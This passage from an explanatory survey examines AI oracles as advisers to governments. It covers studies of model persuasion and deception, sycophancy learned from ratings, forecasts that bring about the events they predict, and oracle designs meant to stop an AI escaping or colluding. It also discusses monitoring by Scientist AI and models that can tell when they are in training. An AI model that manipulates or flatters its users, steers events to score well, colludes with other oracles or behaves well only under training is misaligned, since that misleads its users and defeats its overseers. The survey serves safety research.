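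However, Alex was 70% confident that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. That deceiver had given mostly good advice to earn his trust, and the chess program collapsed before the deceiver could exploit that trust. Alex also turned down a sacrifice that the honest adviser thought would win, because it looked suspicious.

The player in the second game was new to chess and had much stronger advisers. With time running out, one of the deceivers urged him to capture a piece. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but he made the capture and lost. Afterwards he said he was sure that the deceiver who had urged it was lying, so identifying a hostile adviser may not be enough to resist it. Alex had won the first game despite trusting the wrong adviser. Zane got through only these two games, which are far too few to show how often either outcome would happen.

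### How persuasive current models are

In early tests of whether a confined AI could persuade a guard to release it, one person played the AI and another played the guard. There were only a few of these tests, and their rules were informal. Researchers have since tested real models on thousands of people.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most like the doors game, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others discussed each question with a human persuader, who also earned money for succeeding, or with Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader received a random instruction to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner's advice might be unhelpful.

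People who worked alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy less, to 78.0% and 62.4%. Claude was as likely to be told to mislead as to help, so the people it advised averaged about 69%, slightly less than those who worked alone.

The quiz takers became more wary of Claude as the quiz went on. Their acceptance of its wrong suggestions fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their acceptance of its right suggestions didn't fall significantly. They also followed Claude less after questions where they had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. But they could catch the model this way only when they already felt sure of the answer and so didn't need an oracle.

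In 2025, Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that conversations with AI could shift voters' preferences, and Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* that a model's most effective strategy for political persuasion was to supply a lot of information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used that strategy to compare AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

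In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a proposed UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with people who chatted to an AI about a neutral subject.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (percentage points) |
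|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the coaching sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

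The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Restricting an oracle to short, slow answers would therefore remove this advantage, though the oracle might still be as persuasive as a coached champion.

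The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied (correlation 0.05). This is worrying for any plan that relies on readers to reject an oracle's false statements.

The effect extended to small donations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than those who had discussed a neutral subject. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

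Most of this persuasion wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new decision about donating.

None of these experiments tested experienced officials. The participants were online volunteers with no responsibility for the policies, whereas an official has colleagues who argue back and may face consequences for being wrong. Knowledge gave limited protection in the political experiments. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew a good deal about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew little. But someone who has spent a career on the subject would know much more than a well-informed member of the public.

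The risk could also be greater for officials than for volunteers in some respects. Officials may consult the same adviser every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. Persuasion that fades within months can still do lasting damage if an official signs an order while still persuaded.

The models in these studies argued for whatever position the researchers gave them, so the results are evidence of how well a model can persuade. They don't show that it would try to manipulate anyone without being told to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics ("propensity") separately from how far those tactics change what people believe and do ("efficacy"). Its experiments covered public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India.

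### Flattery without a plan

A model can mislead its users even if it has no aims in the wider world. Human raters' approval shapes a chatbot's training, and raters like to hear that they are right. Suppose they compare an answer that points out a serious weakness in a user's plan with one that praises the plan, and they prefer the praise 55 times out of 100. Training that simply maximises ratings will then favour praise every time, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model.

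Kenton and colleagues list compliments, praise and superficial sympathy among the ways a system could manipulate someone into serving its goals. Flattery can fit their definition even when the system isn't promoting any particular course of action and gains only a better rating.

A hostile oracle pushes everyone towards its own goal, whereas a flattering one pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Two ministers who disagree about a blockade could consult the same chatbot and each come away more confident. Neither is likely to be suspicious, because the advice matches what they already believed.

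Flattery is easier to detect than a hostile plan. An official can ask the same question twice in separate sessions, once as a supporter of the blockade and once as an opponent. If the facts are the same and the recommendation changes, the chatbot is responding to the official's opinion. A hostile oracle could pass this test by recommending the same bad option both times.

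## Forecasts that change what they forecast

An oracle with no preferences about the world can still do harm, because people react to its predictions. Suppose a bank's software predicts that a borrower may default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the larger payments make a default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative prediction, a forecast that changes the probability of the event it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, performs an action instead of describing one.

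The bank's forecast helps to make itself true, but other forecasts make themselves false, as when drivers hear that a road will be jammed, take another route and leave the road clear.

### A forecast of war

Suppose a government asks an oracle how likely war with a neighbour is within a year. If the answer is 50% or less, the government does nothing, and the chance of war is 10%. If the answer is higher, the government mobilises its army, the neighbour does the same, and the chance of war rises to 98%.

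The probability of war after the oracle announces a forecast *p* is *f*(*p*). A fixed point is a forecast for which *f*(*p*) = *p*, so it is still correct once people have heard it and reacted. This example has two fixed points, 10% and 98%. A forecast of 70% is not a fixed point, because it triggers mobilisation, as a forecast of 98% does, and so turns out too low.

Both fixed points are calibrated. Over many such crises, war would follow 10% of the 10% forecasts and 98% of the 98% forecasts, so an auditor who compared the forecasts with events would find nothing wrong with either. However, they don't get the same score. Developers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where war counts as 1 and peace as 0. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is

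(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The quantity (*p* − *q*)² is the error in the forecast, and *q*(1 − *q*) reflects how unpredictable the event is. When forecasts have no effect on events, an oracle can improve its expected score only by reducing the error, so it does best by forecasting honestly. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. But when a forecast affects events, the oracle can also improve its score by making the outcome more certain.

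At a fixed point the forecast equals the true probability, so the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the forecast of 10%, and 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 for the forecast of 98%. A system that picks its forecast to minimise expected error will therefore say 98% and bring about the war. It does this because the error is lower, not because it prefers war. If the chance of war without mobilisation were 1%, that forecast would score 0.0099, and the same system would say 1% and make peace likely.

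Researchers already ask AI for forecasts of this kind. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models on a conflict that began after their training ended, so they couldn't recall what happened.

### How a system could come to favour one forecast

Training on historical data doesn't directly reward a model for influencing events, because the events are already over. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways the problem could still arise. A model might search through possible forecasts and compare the scores it expects from each. Developers or customers might keep the systems with the best records, which would favour systems whose forecasts make the world more predictable. Or a model that learned to minimise error on past events might keep minimising error after its release, when it can affect the events it predicts.

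*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a simple test for this tendency. Researchers tell a model that they will do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They repeat the question after telling it that they will ignore its answer. If the model predicts simpler experiments when it expects them to follow its prediction, it may be choosing futures that are easy to forecast.

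A system can also settle on forecasting war without comparing scores. Suppose the government's original forecaster is poor and puts the chance of war at 60%. The government mobilises, war nearly always follows, and retraining the system on these events raises its forecast to 98%. If the original forecast had been 40%, the same procedure would have led to 10%. Perdomo and colleagues call a model that retraining leaves unchanged "performatively stable". As *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains, the data that such a model brings about cannot refute it. An error in the first forecast could therefore determine whether war happens, and the forecaster's later record would look excellent either way.

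An experiment with 201 people in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) shows a mild form of this. It used Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one. The closed box holds a large prize only if a predictor expected the player to take it alone. When an AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, more of them did so over repeated rounds, and its accuracy rose although the AI hadn't improved. When it always predicted that they would take one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. Switching to both boxes may have been sensible, since someone who expects the closed box to be empty loses nothing by taking both. An observer who saw only the rising accuracy could conclude that the AI was getting better at predicting people's choices.

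### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs that are meant to be safe even if the oracle is superintelligent and would like to escape. The counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer, works as follows:

1. People ask a question whose answer a machine can later measure, such as whether war will begin within a year.
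2. The oracle writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will see it.
3. Occasionally, at random, the system erases the answer before anyone reads it. An automated process then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to its accuracy.
4. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

If *E* is the event that the system erases the answer, the reward is

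*R* = *I*ₑ · *S*,

where *S* is the score for accuracy and *I*ₑ is 1 if *E* happens and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that persuades its readers to do something earns the oracle nothing, because whenever there are readers the reward is zero. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody hears from it.

In the war example, a government that receives no forecast doesn't mobilise, so the chance of war after an erasure is 10%. In that case, an answer of 10% has an expected Brier score of 0.09, while an answer of 98% has an expected score of (0.98 − 0.1)² + 0.09, or about 0.86, which is far worse. So the oracle answers 10%, the government reads this and doesn't mobilise, and the forecast remains correct.

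Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount when nobody saw the prediction. When people saw it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on the erased predictions but not on the published ones. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have learned to predict the fixed point for that company, 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), which would have raised the company's profit by three-quarters.

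The counterfactual design suits warnings because the oracle's score does not suffer when people act on them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the answers to be self-negating, since they hope to prevent what the oracle describes. Ordinary scoring penalizes an oracle whose warning works. Suppose an oracle correctly says that war is 60% likely if nothing changes, and the government responds with talks that reduce the chance to 5%. The oracle's expected squared error is then 0.35, compared with 0.24 if the government had ignored the warning.

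### What erasure cannot fix

Erasing answers removes the oracle's reason to influence people, but the answers people read still influence them. If the chance of war without a forecast were 60% instead of 10%, a counterfactual oracle would honestly report 60%. The government would then mobilise, raising the chance to 98%, even though the oracle had nothing to gain from a war.

The design also reveals little about the effects of the oracle's own advice. If a minister asks, "How will the neighbour react when we announce your forecast?", the oracle's reward depends on a world in which there is no forecast to announce. Questions about treatments or policies raise a similar problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise the automated process has no result to score.

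Training is slow because the oracle learns only from erased answers. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle gets one scored example for every hundred questions, and a forecast about the coming year takes a year to score. More frequent erasures would speed up learning but leave the government without advice more often. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variation in which the erasures happen only inside the world model that the system uses to choose its answer. The government then receives every answer, but the forecast depends on how well that model represents a world without the answer.

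When an answer really is erased, people also have to accept going without one. A minister who loses an answer in the middle of a crisis will want to ask another oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. If the original oracle predicts that he will do so, it will forecast a world in which he has read the replacement's answer. If that answer is 98%, then 98% becomes the accurate forecast for the erased oracle too. People get the prediction they want only if no other oracle answers the question either. This would be hard for one government to arrange, and it could not erase the answers that a rival government gets from its own oracle.

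### The low-bandwidth oracle

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, people do read the answers, but the oracle must choose them from a short approved list. Its operators try to exclude any answer that could lead to its release. For example, they might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers. The oracle's reward must also depend on its next answer alone, so that it has no reason to spread a plan over several answers.

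An oracle with this design can answer some questions that a counterfactual oracle can't. Suppose a research agency has a list of projects and wants to know which is most likely to succeed. The agency can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. People can judge the results subjectively, as long as they are hard to fool.

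However, limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent the forecast of war. If the only permitted answers are "10%" and "98%", an oracle rewarded for accuracy will still choose 98%. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this problem and recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The war question fails this test because 10% is the best answer if the oracle gives no answer, while 98% scores best if it does. In their view, the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely event likely just by naming it.

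Splitting a question between oracles can defeat the limit on length. Suppose operators trust messages of up to five bits, which allows 32 possible answers, but need to choose among 1,024. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half would be on the approved list, but together they could form a dangerous message that neither oracle could send alone. The operators can prevent this if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, the oracles could collude.

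### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Another approach lets people read every answer but changes how developers score it. In the war example, the forecast with the best score is at least accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that such accuracy is unusual. When the probability of an event varies smoothly with the forecast, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it, unless it is at an extreme, such as 0% or 100%.

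Suppose the chance of war is 65% plus a tenth of whatever probability the oracle announces. The announced probability then matches the true chance only at the fixed point, about 72.2%. If the oracle exaggerates and says 75%, the true chance rises to 72.5%, which makes the outcome slightly more predictable. The oracle's expected Brier score improves from 0.2006 to 0.2000, even though its forecast no longer matches the true chance. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin that works the same way.

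The exaggeration here is small, but it can be larger. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, and the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

Oesterheld and colleagues also found that better scoring rules can help when there are only two outcomes. If designers know a limit on how strongly a forecast can affect events, they can construct a rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as they like. The rule is awkward to use because the penalty for a given mistake varies enormously with the probability. An AI trained with it might learn to be much more careful with probabilities near two-thirds than with those near one-half. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can give the same guarantee.

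Even a perfect guarantee of honesty wouldn't determine which forecast the system gives in the war example, because 10% and 98% would both be honest answers. A system that maximises its score will choose an extreme fixed point when there are several. Designers might be able to use an asymmetric scoring rule that favours the most peaceful one. But they would then have to decide which outcomes are good, and accuracy was appealing as a standard largely because groups with opposed values could all accept it.

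Oesterheld and colleagues prefer training methods that adjust the forecast to match events but don't reward the system for changing those events. These methods lead to fixed points, but the system doesn't choose among them to improve its score. As with retraining, which fixed point they reach depends on where the process starts, so the government could still end up with the 98% forecast by accident.

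Two proposals address that choice. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) has the oracle answer with a set of probabilities, so that it doesn't choose between self-fulfilling values. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), part of the work on Scientist AI, leaves the choice to a separate part of the system that follows explicit criteria people can audit. The government would have to state in advance that it prefers peace, but nobody would need to hide that preference in a measure of accuracy.

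### Forecasts for each decision

The government could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for the chance of war if it mobilises and the chance if it doesn't. The honest answers would be 98% and 10%. These stay correct whichever option the government chooses, because each already takes the reaction into account.

Such conditional forecasts can also make it possible to answer correctly questions that otherwise have no correct answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few infections and a low one leads to many, so every forecast is wrong, and a system that developers kept retraining would alternate between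 high and low forecasts forever. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it.

However, conditional forecasts bring back an incentive to lie, because developers can only score the forecast for the option that people take. Suppose the oracle truthfully says that war is 98% likely if the government mobilises, but falsely claims it is 99% likely if the government stays calm. The government mobilises to get the lower risk, so nobody finds out that the 99% was false. The oracle's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0196, compared with 0.09 if it had told the truth and the government had stayed calm. Hudson builds on a 2010 result by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, who proved that when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best, this problem affects every scoring rule that treats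 all outcomes alike.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and make them compete. Each one's reward is its own score for accuracy minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero. A forecaster no longer gains by making the world more predictable, because that improves all the forecasters' scores equally.

Suppose forecaster A claims that war is 99% likely without mobilisation, and forecaster B gives the true probability, 10%. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the government believes the more hopeful forecast for each option, so it doesn't mobilise. A's expected Brier score is then about 0.88 and B's is 0.09, which gives B an advantage of 0.79. If both had said 99%, either could have gained the same advantage by switching to the truth, so a shared lie is unstable. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes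 alike must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to arrive at the right incentives by chance.

In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without this competition became good at predicting the results of the actions they steered people towards and worse at predicting the rest. The decisions of the people they advised stopped improving. Competitive training avoided this and also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

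The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Real forecasters make mistakes, and a government that always believes the more hopeful forecaster will tend to act on forecasts that are too optimistic. Hudson's simulations gave good results even when forecasters disagreed, but the simulations were far simpler than a crisis between states. If all the forecasters make the same error, competition between them also can't expose it.

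The options also need enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit without saying what they would order. A forecaster could then influence their order by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. Similarly, "don't mobilise" could mean opening talks or doing nothing, and a gloomy forecast might affect which the government does. Hudson shows that people can search a very large number of detailed options with only a few comparisons. But if the neighbour also hears the forecasts, they can also change events through its reaction, which the government can't control by listing its own options.

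### Advice that an opponent can use

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) examines what happens when an opponent hears an oracle's advice or knows that it exists. The paper mentions performative prediction as a basic problem for oracles, but its proofs concern whether an oracle can help a defender without also helping an attacker.

A chatbot faces this problem when someone asks how a coworker might try to make them unhappy. A worried employee can use the answer for protection, and a bully can use it as a list of ideas. Mattsson and colleagues model the situation as a game in which whatever the defender gains, the attacker loses. Their main theorem says that an oracle cannot meet all three of these conditions:

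- It always tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
- In at least one game, it leaves the attacker unable to work out his.
- It gives the same advice to both, because it can't tell them apart.

The proof relies on the fact that an attacker who knows the defender's best strategy can find his own by solving a set of linear equations, which computer scientists believe is an easier kind of problem than solving the game from scratch. The theorem assumes that the attacker can do this calculation and is at least as good at computing as the defender. An oracle can satisfy any two of the conditions, for example by advising only people its operators have vetted.

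This theorem does not apply to a government with a private oracle, but the government may still be worse off because its opponent knows the oracle exists. In one of the paper's games, a defender without an adviser does best to decline a risky guess, and the attacker's response leaves her with a payoff of 3. If an honest, competent adviser on her side can privately tell her the right answer, she will guess. The attacker expects this and changes his move, which reduces her payoff to 2.

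Public information about military strength can do much more damage. In another game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. He launches a minor attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 2. Suppose an oracle knows her strength and can reveal it with proof. If she is strong, the oracle reveals it, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. If she is weak, the oracle reveals nothing, but the attacker infers from its silence that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

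These games show that such losses are possible, but not how common they are. The defender in the last game could avoid her loss if the oracle were committed in advance to saying nothing about her strength, and if the attacker believed this commitment. But if she turned out to be strong, she and the oracle would both have a reason to break the commitment.

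## Designing an adviser that has no goals of its own

Erasing answers, restricting them to a short list and making forecasters compete are all ways to remove an oracle's reasons to mislead people. Some researchers would rather build a system that never has such reasons because it has no goals. Telling a system to answer as accurately as possible and do nothing else may not achieve this, because that instruction can itself become a goal about the world.

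### Wanting accurate answers and computing them

Suppose a government asks an oracle how large next year's harvest will be. More computing power would improve the forecast, so a system whose goal is accurate answers has a reason to acquire more. It also has a reason to stop its operators from switching it off before it finishes. It would also benefit from a simpler world, because a harvest that has failed completely is the easiest to forecast.

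A pocket calculator gives accurate answers without having any of these reasons. It follows a procedure that ends in the right number, and it never compares the numbers it could display by what would happen afterwards. An oracle of this kind takes a question *x* and its data *D* and returns *P(y | x, D)*, the probability that an answer *y* is correct. A system that wants accuracy returns something else:

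*a\** = the output *a* that maximises *E*[accuracy | the system outputs *a*],

where *E* stands for the expected value. The two systems usually agree, because reporting the true probability is usually the best way to be accurate. They differ when an output can improve accuracy in some other way. If a second data centre would improve the forecasts, a system that wants accuracy may write a report that persuades the government to build one.

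Testers can't tell the two systems apart by asking questions that both answer the same way. Designers who want a system that only computes its answers have therefore focused on how they train it.

### Language models as pure predictors

A language model that has only learned to predict text looks like a system of this kind. It gives a probability for each possible next word, and its training compares those probabilities with documents that already exist. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers using such models as oracles. A user would write the opening of a hypothetical document containing the advice, such as an excellent report from 2035 on preventing crop disease, and the model would predict the rest.

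The result is a prediction of what somebody would write, so a lot depends on who that somebody is. Suppose hostile AIs write 1% of the reports in 2035 and are a thousand times as likely as people to write one this good. After reading the brilliant opening, an accurate model should put the chance of a hostile author at

(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 91%,

and continue the report as that author would. Hubinger and colleagues worried about this because the problem gets worse as users ask for better work.

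Today's chatbots are further from pure predictors because developers go on to train them with reinforcement learning. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* describes how a model generates thousands of responses and receives feedback on each one. Developers now use the same approach to reward models for sequences of actions that solve mathematical or programming problems. During 2024, the best score on one test of real software engineering problems rose from 2% to 71.7%.

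Reinforcement changes what a model's probabilities mean. Developers often penalise the model for straying from its original predictions, and in the ideal case this gives

new probability ∝ old probability × *e*^(*r*/*β*),

where *r* is the reward for a reply and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model expects a blunt reply 60% of the time and a flattering one 40% of the time, and raters give flattery one extra point. With *β* = 0.5, the model flatters 83% of the time. With *β* = 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, and its probabilities say almost nothing about what people would write.

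Going back to pure text prediction would remove the rewards, but Bengio and colleagues think imitation is dangerous too, because a model that learns to write as people do may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Their Scientist AI is meant to avoid acquiring goals from either rewards or imitation.

### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero aims to limit the system's agency by restricting its goals and the actions it can take, while making it as intelligent as possible.

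*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the 2026 paper that sets out the design formally, starts with the training data, requiring every record to be labeled as a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something a named source said on a certain date. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the system learns only that the society wrote this. It must assign its own probability to the claim being true.

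This separation lets people ask what is true rather than what an expert or a flatterer would say. Bengio's team expects the system to learn the difference because a few facts can explain many claims. If a neighbouring country has called up its reserves, that fact could explain a railway worker's complaint, a newspaper report and a ministry's unusually detailed denial. The team treats this as an assumption that needs testing. The assumption matters a great deal for advice to governments because much of their information about rivals consists of claims. Intentions are even harder to determine because nobody can observe them directly.

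The 2025 design has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses them to give probabilities for answers. In the 2026 version, an Explainer and a Predictor do roughly these two jobs. They handle a difficult question as follows:

1. The Explainer proposes statements that might bear on the answer, such as "The neighbour has called up its reserves."
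2. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is.
3. It estimates the answer under different combinations of true and false statements.
4. The system averages these estimates, giving more weight to likelier combinations.

If the chance of war is 40% with a call-up and 5% without one, and a call-up is 20% likely, the overall chance of war is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%. The user can see the statements behind this figure and question any of them.

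The probabilities are Bayesian: the system starts with a probability for every theory and revises it according to how well the theory explains the data. Shorter theories start with higher probabilities. Suppose one theory says that a drug is harmless, another says that it injures 10% of patients, and both start at 50%. Twenty patients then take it without injury. This result was certain under the first theory but had a probability of only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, under the second, so the second theory's probability falls to 0.12 / (1 + 0.12), or about 11%. Because the second theory hasn't been ruled out, the system reports a risk of about 1% for the next patient, whereas a system that used only the best theory would report no risk. *AI and World Models* (2026), in its summary of Bengio's proposal, describes the system as giving several possible answers with their probabilities instead of a single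 answer.

Scientist AI is more a predictor and question-answerer than a full adviser. It can estimate a treaty's effects, but it would record "we ought to sign" as somebody's opinion, and the paper offers no guarantee that it would converge on moral truth. People would still have to score the outcomes to turn a forecast into a recommendation.

### Training that ignores consequences

Developers would train the Predictor to minimise a quantity *J*, which is zero if all the Predictor's probabilities match the Bayesian ones and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate the Bayesian probabilities exactly for a problem of this size, but more computing power should bring the Predictor closer to them. Bengio and colleagues say that current AI systems, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power.

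Training must not reward any version of the Predictor for what happens after it gives its answers. This rules out ordinary reinforcement, as well as releasing ten versions and keeping the one with the best record. Developers can add later events to the training data for the next system, but must not use them to reward the current one. The Predictor still has to learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including those of its own answers.

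The paper calls this property consequence-invariance and defines it mathematically. Roughly, training must treat two futures alike if they are mirror images and the system's starting assumptions don't distinguish them. In one example, a marker moves left or right along a line at each step, and the Predictor's forecast affects the odds of each move. A Predictor that always steered the marker towards position 5 would break the symmetry, because its mirror image would steer towards −5. The rule does allow steering towards 0, because the mirror image would also steer towards 0.

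The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the system's language can express them. The paper does not analyse either question. A mirror image is easy to define for position 5 but much harder to define for a war.

### The chance of a dangerous predictor

No real system would match the Bayesian answers perfectly, so the paper's main theorem covers imperfect ones. It sorts all possible predictors into bands with similar values of *J*. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* a limit on how many times training can multiply that share. Then, at every stage of training,

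probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* · *R*.

If *R* is one in a trillion and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion.

The inequality follows easily from the definitions, but showing that *C* and *R* are small is difficult. Bengio's team expects *C* to be small because no training signal points towards dangerous predictors. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and serious harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

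The paper gives this figure only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. A predictor that generally underestimated slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one predictor in a million had that bias, *R* would be at least one in a million, a much weaker guarantee than the paper's figure.

Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* directly. Researchers could disprove the claim by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove it. The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian answers, so it doesn't count harm from a hazard that the data did not reveal.

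### Judging whether an action is safe

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, helping researchers build more intelligent systems safely, and checking the actions that AI agents propose. To check an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of various harms, and a separate program blocks the action if the risk is too high.

The 2026 paper applies the same kind of check to the Predictor's own answers. People first specify a harmful event *H*. The system then compares the probability *p* of *H* if it releases the answer with the probability if it withholds the answer, using the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds by at least a chosen threshold *α*.

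This measure allows a larger increase in the probability of a harm that is already likely than of a rare one. With *α* = 0.5, the system would block an answer that raised the chance of war from 0.1% to 0.2%, but it could release one that raised the chance from 30% to 41%. A government could choose a lower threshold for a crisis. However, the paper also assumes that silence is the cautious choice, and withholding a warning may be more dangerous than giving it.

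Small increases can also add up. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of war by 0.4, every one would be within the limit for a single answer, but together they could raise the chance of war from 0.1% to about 5%. The paper notes that a limit on each answer doesn't guarantee a limit on the total, and suggests a risk budget for the whole series.

Bengio wants a Scientist AI used as a guard to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. That would mean training it at the same scale as the most advanced agents. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one layer of protection alongside independent verification and operational controls.

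### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero began with about $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. TRT World reports that it planned to start with open-source models, demonstrate the method, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for full-scale training. In January 2026, Bengio said he had become convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. He credited a line of research rather than a single discovery, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026).

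The published evidence for the design is still almost entirely theoretical. LawZero's research list doesn't describe a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper proposes experiments but doesn't report any. It specifies what sorting facts from claims must achieve, without giving a complete method for it. LawZero (2026) announced on 27 July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale.

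In one LawZero experiment on existing language models, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, either by switching off part of the activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

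Developers have used the first kind during training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use, so a model might be able to tell whether it is being trained. That would matter for any system that behaved well only during training. But the experiment didn't test whether a model would use the information in this way, and none of the models tested was a Scientist AI.

### Goals that nobody asked for

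Critics of goalless designs argue that agency could arise in training even if nobody rewards it. A network trained to solve many hard problems might develop an internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, since such a process is useful for many tasks. If that process came to pursue something besides accurate prediction, the network could still score well in training.

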